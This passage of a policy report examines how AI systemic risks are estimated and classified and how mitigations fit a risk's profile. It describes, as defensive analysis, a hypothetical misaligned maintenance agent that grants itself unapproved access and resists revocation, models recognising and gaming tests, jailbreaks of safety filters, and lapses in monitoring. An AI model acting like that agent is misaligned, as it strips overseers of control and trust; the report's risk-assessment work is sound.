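Predicting a benchmark score is also much easier than predicting a crime. Lorenz and Fritz therefore used simulated panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts, two on cyberattacks and one on melting ice sheets. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most questions. A persistent gap between them in a ransomware study came from an ambiguous question. The researchers could reword it and run the simulated panel again, which would be expensive with human experts. Fritz is also an author of the cyber study, so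 this work is not fully independent of it.

Agreement with human experts is weak evidence of accuracy when nobody knows whether those experts are right. Jackson and colleagues also see a circularity in using AI models to estimate the danger of AI models. A future model that recognised the purpose of the questions might bias its answers. For now, simulated experts seem most useful for finding unclear questions and testing how much an estimate depends on its assumptions, while people make the estimates used to decide whether to release a model.

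### Whether the figures are worth having

Success at hacking exercises may not predict real harm. Workshop participants considered benchmarks most useful for showing that a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely people are to use it or how much damage they would do. AI models may also have been trained on the tasks, or may behave differently when they recognise a test. In some cases, the tasks clearly don't match the harm being estimated. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for tricking people, so they used hacking tasks to estimate AI's effect on phishing, the scenario with the largest increase.

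They reply that the alternatives are often worse or impossible. A trial comparing attackers with and without AI would be better evidence, but nobody can run one with a state's intelligence service or on an AI model that doesn't exist yet, and the results soon go out of date. This is a good argument for using benchmarks as one source of evidence, but it doesn't make the experts' inferences from exercises to real crimes more reliable. Better trials are still worth funding where they are possible.

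Shared blind spots are harder to correct. Experts read the same reports and may all overlook the same kind of attack. The modellers publish the experts' reasons so that outsiders can find mistakes and correct the estimates that depend on them, but this does not help with scenarios the experts missed. Workshop participants suspected that many current estimates are effectively lower bounds, because they add up only the modelled scenarios.

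Precise figures can also give a false impression of knowledge. Jackson and colleagues found that small changes in poorly supported assumptions sometimes alter the result greatly, and workshop participants doubted that adding detail would help while there is so little data. Malcolm Murray, who led the SaferAI work, is also an author of the workshop report, so at least one of the modellers seems to accept much of this criticism.

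They answer that vague words are worse, because nobody can prove them wrong. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware, but a company that predicts a tenfold increase has to find its mistake if the damage stays flat. One of the SaferAI risk models predicts that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both steals and locks data. Security companies could check this prediction, but even if it came true, it would be hard to prove that AI was the cause, because AI capabilities, defences and criminals' habits all change at the same time.

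Uncertain estimates like those in the cyber study are more useful for choosing between defences than for showing that a risk is below a limit. Suppose two risk models put the yearly damage at EUR 20 million and EUR 200 million, but in both, better passwords prevent twice as much damage as staff training. A hospital can choose better passwords without knowing which total is right, but a regulator with a limit of EUR 100 million can't tell whether the AI model is acceptable.

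Jackson and colleagues suggest using several risk models with different structures, as weather forecasters do. They discuss one alternative, a larger Bayesian network that includes defenders' actions and estimates the probability of crossing a set threshold. It can represent more of the relations between quantities, but the number of estimates it needs grows quickly. A yes-or-no event that depends on ten others can require 2^10, or 1,024, probabilities. Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

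### What the Code requires and what companies publish

The Code requires providers to model each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity. It calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues found that it doesn't define the term and that experts haven't agreed on which methods qualify. The Code also accepts a word such as "critical" or a cell in a grid as an estimate, so a provider can comply without giving a percentage.

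The main conclusions companies publish are usually about capabilities. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 stayed below its threshold for novel weapons, and OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical. These findings are important, but neither is an estimate of how many attacks to expect or how much harm they would do. Touzet and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that public attempts to estimate AI risk were largely limited to measuring capabilities. Providers' reports to the AI Office may contain more than the public sees.

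Some of the gap exists because organisations don't do what experts already agree they should. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish this from problems that lack a scientific answer, and report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company can't estimate the probability of a scenario it hasn't listed, and listing scenarios doesn't require any new method.

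The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies can't yet support such a specific figure, but they could publish a range for each scenario, along with the period it covers, the baseline, the assumed safeguards and how the errors are related. Touzet and colleagues propose that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

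## How consistently the dimensions can be applied

Regulators can compare two companies' risk estimates only if both companies describe the same risk in the same way. If one company records the risk of AI agents deleting hospital files as "AI agent, unintentional" and the other records it as "no clear actor, intent unknown", the difference reflects how the companies classify risks, and it doesn't help the regulator assess the risk to hospitals.

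Nobody seems to have tested all five dimensions together. The closest tests sort AI risks and incidents by similar dimensions, mainly who caused the harm and whether anyone intended it.

### Sorting 1,725 listed risks

The largest exercise of this kind is the AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues collected 74 documents that classify AI risks and copied out 1,725 risks as their authors had presented them. They then sorted these by entity (who or what causes the risk), intent and timing. Their definition of intent is broad, counting any expected outcome of pursuing a goal as intentional.

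The team began with a classification that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016, tried it on samples of the risks and revised it three times. Three team members did the coding. Each risk had one coder, who discussed it with the others when necessary. The coders followed the original authors' wording and did not guess at an intent the authors had left out. They could code 1,480 risks, or 86%. Most of the rest had too little detail or did not describe a risk.

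| Question | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The paper's main text gives 21% for "other" entities, and its supplementary table gives 20%. The figure is hard to interpret because the category combines risks that arise from people and AI interacting, risks whose cause is ambiguous, and risks whose authors never specified a cause. Slattery and colleagues note that authors rarely discussed interaction explicitly. 8% of all coded risks are "other" on entity, intent and timing, which suggests vague descriptions more than complicated causes. The figure therefore does not show that a fifth of AI risks come from interaction between people and AI.

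Authors also describe similar risks differently. Among entries about AI concentrating power in a few hands, 35% present the outcome as intentional, 33% present it as unintentional, and 31% leave the intent unclear. Authors agree much more about the cause of false or misleading information, which 87% of entries attribute to AI.

All these shares measure what authors wrote about, not how often harm occurs. A risk listed in ten documents can count ten times, even if it has never happened. Only 7% of the documents cover risks from interactions among AI agents, yet about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

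### Sorting incidents

Incident records are closer to what happens in practice. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to apply the Repository's categories to reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of alleged harms and near misses. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview* classifies about half of the incidents as intentional, compared with 35% of the Repository's listed risks, and 2% as arising before deployment, compared with 13%.

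The difference on intent depends partly on how coders treat unclear cases. If we leave out the 30% of listed risks marked "other", exactly half of the rest are intentional.

Deliberate harm makes up a growing share of the reports. An earlier version of the tracker, MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025. The share of incidents classed as intentional and the share attributed to humans both rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the repository's *Incident Timeline*. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

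Misuse may really be growing that fast, but some of the rise could come from how incidents are reported. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the database depends on volunteers, most of whom submit news articles they happen to read. They are likely to submit a story about a shocking deepfake, but probably not one about a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Because the deepfake has an obvious culprit and the credit model doesn't, this bias probably inflates the share of recorded harm that is intentional.

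Counts also depend on how a database defines one incident. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and a similar OECD monitor held 9,218. The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about an old incident can become a new entry. The team searched for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm and found 77 matching OECD entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general reports, three individual cases remained.

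Even an accurate count of harms wouldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous to use, because the amount of use changes too. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support over suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to 33%. These figures are rough, since the team had to apply OpenAI's data to every other chatbot. The researchers couldn't classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't disclose whom they target.

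### Measuring agreement between coders

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one value is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two assessors sort 100 risks by intent. Their expected agreement is how often their labels would match if each assessor assigned labels at random but kept the same number of risks under each label.

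| | B: intentional | B: unintentional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: intentional | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| A: unintentional | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two assessors agree on 65 + 15 = 80 of the 100 risks, or 80%. By chance, they would both choose "intentional" 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time and "unintentional" 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time, so they would agree 62% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.47, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The assessors achieved a little under half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. By a common convention, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate".

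Two coders can have high raw agreement even if they never agree on which incidents have a rare value. If each labels 2% of incidents "before deployment" but they never choose the same ones, they still agree on 96% of incidents, while their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is slightly below zero.

### What the published figures cover

Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way, and they recommend that someone do so. The MIT team took a first step with a pilot on incidents, described in MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two people with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents by rating the severity of ten kinds of harm, choosing a risk level under the EU AI Act, and applying the Repository's categories.

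Three other studies tested narrower classifications. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures in AI services by root cause, such as faulty infrastructure or a badly configured model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) compares its author's labels for six classes of AI failure with those of an engineer at Meta. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) compares how a researcher and language models labeled whether incidents involved relying too much on AI.

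| Source | What the coders judged | Incidents compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause | 31 | Kappa 0.89 |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Class of failure | 20 | 100% |
| *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* | Overreliance or not | 100 | Kappa 0.53 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | EU risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
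| MIT AI Risk Repository | Severity of harm | 10 | Weighted kappa 0.31 |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for close ratings, so a disagreement between 2 and 3 lowers the score less than one between 1 and 4. The low figure for severity is discouraging, because the two reviewers read the same reports and followed the same instructions. But the sample is only ten incidents, so changing a single label on the EU risk level would shift raw agreement by ten percentage points.

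The perfect score is limited evidence of reliability because it covers only 20 incidents. Coders who disagreed on 14% of incidents would still agree on 20 in a row about 5% of the time. The engineers' 0.89 is better evidence that training helps. Two of them first coded about a fifth of the incidents, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules before the main coding began. But their categories were also more concrete than intent or severity, so they may have been easier to agree on.

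Some categories are hard even for one person to apply. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a single reviewer sorted 1,200 incidents into types of security risk. The reviewer's first labels differed from the language models' consensus 75% of the time, which the paper attributes to ambiguous categories. Because only one person labeled the incidents, it is unknown whether a second reviewer would have agreed.

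Most of the five dimensions seem to have no agreement figure. Severity has one, the MIT pilot's 0.31. For actor and intent, the pilot measured only raw agreement and pooled entity, intent and timing into one score, so neither dimension has its own kappa. The engineers' root causes come closest to testing origin, but they don't correspond to capabilities or distribution. Novelty and probability have nothing comparable. In *ASTRA*, a framework for classifying AI risks in India, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) argue that assessors often can't estimate probability accurately, but can and must assess severity.

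Language models could make coding cheaper. Every model in the MIT pilot comfortably passed the human benchmark on entity, intent and timing, but that benchmark was low. It measured how often the two reviewers agreed with each other, whereas the models were compared with the labels the reviewers settled on after discussion. Suppose the reviewers agree on 24 of 30 labels and settle the other six by choosing one reviewer's answer. The reviewers then match the final labels 27 times out of 30 on average. A model that matches 25 would pass the benchmark of 24 but still do worse than the average reviewer.

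### Values that overlap

Assessors who understand a case can still disagree because two values fit it. If someone uses an AI model to make a malicious deepfake, most people would call that deliberate misuse, but Aggarwal and colleagues classify it as a design flaw because the model lacked adequate safeguards. They count any risk as a safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. Much misuse meets that test, since a new version could nearly always refuse more requests.

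The two descriptions conflict only when a form has a single box for the cause. If the form has separate headings for origin and intent, the assessor can record the missing safeguards under origin and the person's purpose under intent.

Overlap within one dimension is harder to deal with. The draft allows several values at once, so an assessor can record a state, a group, an individual and an AI agent in 15 combinations, including each one alone. With "none", the actor dimension has 16 possible entries instead of five. One assessor of the espionage campaign that used Claude might record "state and group" and another "group and AI agent". If only identical entries count as agreement, they disagree completely, although both named the group.

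Slattery and colleagues avoided this by giving each risk exactly one value and putting risks that fitted two values under "other". This makes coding simpler but no longer distinguishes "both" from "unknown". A better solution is to ask a yes-or-no question about each value. The two assessors would then agree about the group and the individual and disagree about the state and the agent, so they would know what to discuss. The MIT team is considering a similar approach for its tracker, scoring the relevance of every category instead of choosing one.

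### Dimensions that depend on each other

The five entries in a profile are not independent of each other. In the Repository, about 60% of the risks attributed to humans are intentional, compared with roughly 20% of those attributed to AI. Some of this dependence follows from the definitions. For instance, if no one drives a risk, no one can intend the harm.

An assessor who gets the actor wrong is likely to get the intent wrong too. Suppose investigators find that hospital records have been deleted and blame a criminal gang. They will almost certainly record the act as "intentional". If they then discover that an AI agent deleted the records to clear storage space, they will have to correct both entries. Novelty and probability are also connected, because an assessor who finds no precedent has no past frequency on which to base an estimate of probability.

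Dependence also affects how often two complete profiles match. If assessors agree 80% of the time on each of five dimensions, and their disagreements are unrelated, their profiles will be identical only 33% of the time. If all their disagreements fall on the same risks, their profiles will be identical 80% of the time and differ on all five dimensions the other 20%. A study of agreement should therefore report results for each dimension as well as for the whole profile.

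Assessors can reduce these errors by identifying the actor first and then looking for separate evidence of intent. The Hugging Face attack shows how wrong it can be to assume that an incident was an accident because an AI caused it.

### Whether the legal category is too uncertain

Assessors can agree on every dimension and still disagree about whether a risk is systemic. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act turned scientific uncertainty about general-purpose AI models into a legal category without resolving it. Legislators didn't know which harms to expect, so they wrote a definition broad enough to cover almost anything. The accompanying tests compare a new model with the capabilities and computing power of earlier ones. They can establish that a model falls under the rules, but not which harms its provider has to prevent.

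Someone else then has to decide what the category contains. Carey points out that the Act leaves much of this to the Code of Practice, which AI companies helped to shape, and to the providers' own assessments. Because the companies have most of the expertise, they may be able to limit the category to risks they can measure. As evidence, Carey cites the Code's third draft, which moved risks to fundamental rights onto a list that providers only had to consider. (He also objects that the Act regulates models more closely than the systems built on them.)

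The criticism is only partly right about the final Code. Its independent chairs specified four systemic risks, so signatories can't disagree about whether cyber offence qualifies. They can still reach different conclusions about other risks, including those to fundamental rights. For example, one provider may decide that its model's effect on elections is a systemic risk, while a competitor with a very similar model decides that it isn't.

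Defenders of the definition can reply that a flexible category can adapt as the technology changes. ChatGPT appeared after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and legislators had to add general-purpose models during the negotiations. A fixed list of dangers from the original proposal would have been out of date before the law took effect. The present definition is tied to whichever models are most advanced, and the Commission can adjust the computing threshold without a new law.

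One of Carey's own examples supports this reply, because it shows how a detailed rule can lock in a mistake. The EU once regulated the mesh of fishing nets to protect small fish, and scientists later questioned whether it was wise to catch the large ones instead. Carey accepts that rigid rules make it harder for regulators to adapt, and he doesn't want these models left unregulated.

Regulators can stay flexible about which risks count and still be precise about how to describe them. Each year, they could give several providers the same 20 written scenarios, publish how often their answers matched, and clarify the definitions that caused the most trouble. The MIT pilot provides some evidence that such clarifications help. After the team added five to its instructions on EU risk levels, the best model's agreement with the experts rose to at least the human benchmark, although the team tested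 the new wording on the same ten incidents it had used to write it. The definitions could change every year, as long as all providers used the same version.

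## How a risk's profile guides the choice of mitigation

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* didn't link particular values of its risk dimensions to particular mitigations. Its severity tiers, like the final Code's risk tiers, help a provider decide how strong its safeguards should be, but not which kind it needs. For example, if a criminal gang and a misaligned agent exploited the same hacking skills, the tier would be the same, but vetting customers would stop only the gang.

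### What each dimension decides

A risk's origin shows where to put a control. A provider can correct a model's harmful propensity through training. If the risk depends on who can reach the model, the provider has to control access. If the risk comes from the model's setting, such as an agent's permission to delete files, the control belongs in deployment, and often only the customer can apply it.

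Who drives a risk determines whom the control has to stop. If no one drives it, the control has to protect the people at risk or change the rules for everyone. People at risk can rarely protect themselves. In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks, and gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models.

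Intent determines whether a control has to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it. An "Are you sure?" prompt prevents many accidental deletions but won't deter an attacker. Controls against attackers and misaligned agents need testing by people who try to break them, and must also cover the other routes an attacker or agent might switch to.

A risk's novelty affects how much a provider should study it and how wide a safety margin to leave. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its true ability reaches 60 on some scale. If the provider knows from experience that true ability is at most 10% above the measured score, it can wait for a score of about 54 before adding safeguards. For an unfamiliar skill, where true ability might be 50% above the score, it should add them at a score of 40.

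Probability and severity determine how urgent a control is and whether it should prevent the harm, limit it or help people recover. Suppose a fault affects 50 hospitals a year and costs each EUR 200,000. Faster recovery that cuts each loss by 80% saves EUR 8 million a year, as much as preventing the fault at 40 of the 50 hospitals. When the harm is irreversible, mitigation has to rely more on prevention.

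Severity also affects how strict a control should be. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI developers, recommends filters and trained refusals against both cyberattacks and biological weapons. It accepts a "best-effort" version for cyberattacks, but for biological weapons it requires testers to spend thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past them. METR warns that even these example measures might not be sufficient.

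The table applies this reasoning to each value.

| Dimension and value | Reasoning | Example control |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: capabilities | The model has a dangerous skill | Remove hazardous material from the training data |
| Origin: distribution | The wrong people can reach the model | Vet customers before giving them advanced access |
| Origin: propensities | The model behaves badly even for honest users | Retrain the model and test it again |
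| Origin: other affordances | The model has more power than its task needs | Reduce its permissions |
| Origin: context | The damage depends on conditions outside the model | Keep backups offline |
| Actor: state | It can spend heavily and wait for years | Give the weights the strongest available protection |
| Actor: group | It has limited money and needs access | Vet and monitor accounts |
| Actor: individual | There are many of them, mostly unskilled | Apply filters to every user |
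| Actor: AI agent | It already works inside someone's systems | Require human approval for high-stakes actions |
| Actor: none | Replacing one participant changes little | Bind all participants to the same rule |
| Intent: intentional | Attackers search for gaps | Pay testers to break the control |
| Intent: accident | People make mistakes but don't search for gaps | Add confirmation steps |
| Intent: misalignment | The agent may try another route | Use containment that doesn't rely on its cooperation |
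| Novelty: precedented | Past cases show what works | Adopt a proven security standard |
| Novelty: unprecedented | Estimates may be far off | Release in stages, with a wide safety margin |
| Low impact, high probability | The harm is common enough to measure and repair | Set up complaints and quick corrections |
| High impact, low probability | There may be no chance to learn from a first case | Prevent it before release and prepare an emergency plan |
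| High expected impact | Every month of delay is costly | Suspend the feature until a fix works |

### A small group seeking a biological weapon

Suppose a few people with some money but little training want to make a known pathogen and hope a general-purpose model will supply the expertise they lack.

- Origin: capabilities (expert guidance) and distribution (the group can get an account).
- Driving actor: a group.
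- Intent: intentional.
- Novelty: a new route to a known harm.
- Probability and severity: high impact, probability low but poorly known.

The two origins suggest two sets of controls. The provider can keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model learns less of it. It can also restrict advanced biology to vetted users and filter everyone else's prompts and the responses they receive. Publishing the weights would let people bypass the vetting and the filters, and METR's template rules out publication for a model at this level.

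Because dangerous users are so rare, most of the people stopped by vetting will be innocent. Suppose 100,000 people use the model for biology and ten of them are dangerous. A check that flags 90% of the dangerous users and 1% of the others will flag nine dangerous people and about 1,000 honest ones. Banning them all would greatly hinder legitimate research. METR suggests a milder option, in which the provider sends biology requests from unvetted users to a less capable model. Honest users who haven't been vetted would then get weaker answers but keep their accounts.

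The group might also try to steal the weights. The template's security goal is to stop most malicious attackers, which may be enough against a small group but probably isn't against a state's intelligence service. If the assessor changed the actor to "state", the filters could stay the same, but the security budget would have to rise considerably.

The new route justifies spending on research, such as a repeat of the novice laboratory trial with current models. The severity justifies having the safeguards ready before a model is released. Prevention may still fail, so governments also need disease surveillance and medical stockpiles. These also help against natural outbreaks, so they would be worth having even if AI turned out to give novices little help.

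### Loss of control of a misaligned agent

In the second case, a company uses an AI agent to maintain its computer systems. The agent gives itself access that nobody approved because this helps it finish its tasks, and it interferes when staff try to revoke that access.

- Origin: propensities (it oversteps its limits), affordances (it has broad access) and capabilities (it is skilled enough to succeed).
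- Driving actor: an AI agent.
- Intent: no human intends the harm; the agent acts towards a goal and may try other routes.
- Novelty: smaller incidents have happened, but a lasting loss of control would be unprecedented.
- Probability and severity: potentially very high impact, probability unknown.

Vetting customers does not help here. The provider should avoid training that rewards the agent for overstepping its limits. The company should give the agent only the permissions each task needs, monitor it, and have a person approve actions with serious consequences. The agent should not be able to reach backups or the controls for shutting it down.

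These controls also have to be ready earlier than those against the biological group, because a misaligned agent can cause harm while its developer is still using it internally, whereas the group can do nothing with the model until they get access. METR's template therefore sets several requirements that must be met before a developer internally uses an agent capable of sabotage, while most of its biological safeguards apply before release to outsiders.

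An extra layer of protection helps if it catches dangerous actions that the other layers miss. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, only 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when both miss the same ones. A provider should therefore test the safeguards together as well as separately.

Because nobody has experienced the worst outcome, the company should begin with work where a failure would do little harm and expand the agent's role as evidence accumulates. This is slower than giving the agent full access on the first day, and a competitor may move faster. But it lets the company discover a bad propensity while it can still repair the damage.

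### Large-scale discrimination through a widely used model

In the third case, thousands of employers use products built on the same model to decide which job applicants to interview. The model gives lower scores to equally qualified people from one ethnic group.

- Origin: propensities (bias) and context (many employers rely on one model).
- Driving actor: the provider, because a more careful one would reduce the harm at every employer.
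- Intent: unintentional.
- Novelty: a familiar harm on an unusual scale.
- Probability and severity: high probability, moderate harm to each person, high expected impact.

Account screening doesn't help here either, and neither does most security against theft. The provider needs to find the bias and correct it in training, and employers need to check that the correction works in their own hiring. These checks need enough data, but they don't need to withstand an attack, because nobody is trying to defeat them.

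Suppose employers interview 30% of other applicants but only 24% of equally qualified applicants from this group. If 500,000 people from the group apply in a year, about 30,000 fewer of them get an interview than if the rates were equal. An employer with 40 such applicants would interview about 10 instead of 12, a difference that could easily be chance. Seeing the pattern requires pooling results from many employers, which the provider is well placed to organise, although privacy law may limit the data it can collect.

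Correcting the model won't help the people it has already rejected. Because the harm is frequent and partly repairable, they should be able to find out that AI was involved, get a person to reconsider their application, and claim compensation. The expected impact is high enough that employers should stop using the scores if the provider can't correct them quickly. Human recruiters may be biased too, so employers who go back to them should measure the recruiters' decisions in the same way.

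### When one label covers two causes

"Cyber offence" can cover both criminals who misuse a model and misaligned agents that attack systems on their own. Suppose misuse accounts for 70% of the expected harm and misalignment for 30%. Suppose also that account screening removes 90% of the harm from misuse, and containment removes 90% of the harm from misalignment.

| Controls | Remaining from misuse | Remaining from misalignment | Total remaining |
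|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Account screening | 7% | 30% | 37% |
| Containment | 70% | 3% | 73% |
| Both | 7% | 3% | 10% |

A provider that recorded the risk only as "intentional" would expect screening to remove 90% of it, but screening removes 63%. Misalignment then accounts for 81% of the remaining risk. Halving the remaining misuse through better screening would reduce the total risk by 3.5 percentage points, while containment would reduce it by 27.

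In practice, the 70% and 30% shares would be guesses. If the true shares were 40% and 60%, screening alone would leave 64% of the harm and containment alone would leave 46%, so containment would be the better control to adopt first. Using both would leave 10% whatever the shares are, which is a good reason to use both when nobody knows the split. The example assumes that each control affects only one cause, but containment might also hinder some criminals.

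Published risk categories can mix causes in the same way. The Delphi study has a category called "dangerous capabilities", which includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. Its experts put the chance of a catastrophe from this category by 2030 at 21.5% if organisations and governments added no new AI safeguards. A provider can't tell from that figure whether to spend money on screening or containment. The study also has a category for weapons and cyberattacks, for which the equivalent figure is 21.0%. Its researchers acknowledge that the two categories overlap, so adding the figures would count some harm twice.

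### What experts recommended in 2024

Few people had compared mitigations systematically when the EU began drafting its Code. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate 27 measures that providers could take. They contacted 303 people and received 76 complete responses, mostly from universities and non-profit organisations.

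The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias and discrimination. The researchers selected eight measures that did well both in these ratings and when each expert picked a combination of ten measures. The table shows how agreement varied across the four kinds of risk.

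| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| External assessment of the provider's testing | 63% | 83% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59% | 79% |
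| Limits on intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51% | 78% |
| Input and output filtering | 51% | 84% |

Support for whistleblower protections varied by only nine percentage points across risks, compared with 33 for filtering. This fits the argument for choosing mitigations by a risk's profile, because an employee can report almost any kind of problem, whereas a filter works best when the provider can recognise a dangerous request.

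The experts also judged measures differently depending on the risk. Several thought that pre-deployment assessments were better suited to biological risks and threats to infrastructure, which are concrete enough to test, than to effects on democracy. They thought that carefully selecting training data was useful against bias, but many doubted that a provider could make a model "unlearn" bias after training. Some called bias a well-defined problem that auditors could check for, while others doubted that auditors would find it.

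At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible. They most often called customer screening (9%) and unlearning (8%) infeasible. The screening result matters for the biological case, where vetting is one of the main controls.

The survey has several weaknesses. People from industry made up 17% of those contacted but only 8% of those who responded, so the sample included few of the people who would have to make the measures work. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may have made the ratings too optimistic.

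The percentages also don't show how much a measure would help. If 91% of experts agree that incident reporting reduces a risk, they may all expect only a small reduction. Some participants wanted scenarios that matched measures to specific threats, such as a state developing a new pathogen. A completed profile would have given them much of that information.

Of the eight measures, only filtering directly blocks a harmful request or answer. The other seven mainly help people discover problems or decide what to do about them. An audit may reveal that a model discriminates, for example, but someone still has to choose a correction. These general measures therefore can't replace controls chosen for a particular risk.

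### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Audits and risk assessments, which the experts preferred, both depend on testing models before release. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that such testing had become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A clean audit is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than the experts might have assumed in 2024, especially when the risk is misalignment. Tests for biased hiring decisions are probably less vulnerable, as long as the test applications look like real ones.

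*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on filtering. It describes filters that Anthropic built to block questions and answers about dangerous weapons. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests. A later version refused only slightly more ordinary requests than an unfiltered model. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a similar version in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels of the challenge. Filters can make misuse much harder, but the provider still needs to monitor accounts for people who get through.

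Removing dangerous material from training data has shown promise as well. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with small models, which did no worse at unrelated tasks and resisted extensive attempts to train the missing knowledge back in. This makes data filtering one of the few controls that can still work after a developer releases a model's weights. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the method is less reliable for a model that can search the internet.

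Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. The companies acted on uncertain evidence, and their decisions don't show how many attacks the safeguards prevented. There is less to report on discrimination because the 2026 edition of their report focused on risks at the frontier of AI and left out bias, which the previous edition had covered.

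A company may also have a measure and not use it. OpenAI, for example, wasn't running its monitoring software on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The survey left out this kind of failure because it assumed that companies would carry out each measure well.

Experts in the Delphi study estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, with and without "pragmatic" and cost-effective mitigations.

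| Risk | No new mitigations | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts expected mitigation to help with every risk, but they still gave each of the 24 at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe. The estimate for competition fell by more than half, although no single actor drives that risk. The drop may reflect confidence in rules that bind everyone, but the study can't confirm this. The researchers described the mitigations in one sentence, so each expert may have imagined a different set. The experts' forecasts are also opinions, which are weaker evidence than a test of an actual safeguard.

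### When a profile misleads

A profile can lead a provider to the wrong control if the assessor has misidentified the actor. Suppose a provider expects criminals to open accounts in false names and builds a vetting system that catches every such account. If 20% of misuse comes through accounts that criminals have stolen from real hospitals, that misuse will continue, because the hospitals pass the vetting. Monitoring account activity would catch some of it. For a severe risk, at least one control should work even if the profile's actor entry is wrong.

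Choosing controls one risk at a time can also waste money. Suppose a specialised control reduces one EUR 10 million risk by 80%, saving EUR 8 million. A general control at the same price reduces four such risks by 30% each, saving EUR 12 million. A team responsible for only one of the four would choose the specialised control, since the general one would save it EUR 3 million. Someone therefore has to compare the risks' profiles and look for controls that reduce several of them.

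Protecting a model's weights is a good candidate for a control that addresses several risks. METR's template requires the same standard of security for models with dangerous cyber skills, models with biological expertise and models that can speed up AI research. But if several risks depend on one control, its failure exposes the provider to all of them. Controls can also conflict. Keeping records of users' conversations helps a provider detect misuse, but it also creates a collection of private information that thieves may want.

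Providers can reasonably adopt every sensible measure that imposes little burden, such as whistleblower protections, without consulting risk profiles. The profiles matter more for burdensome measures. Strict customer vetting, for example, would inconvenience thousands of honest customers without doing anything about biased hiring scores.

### Revising a profile after release

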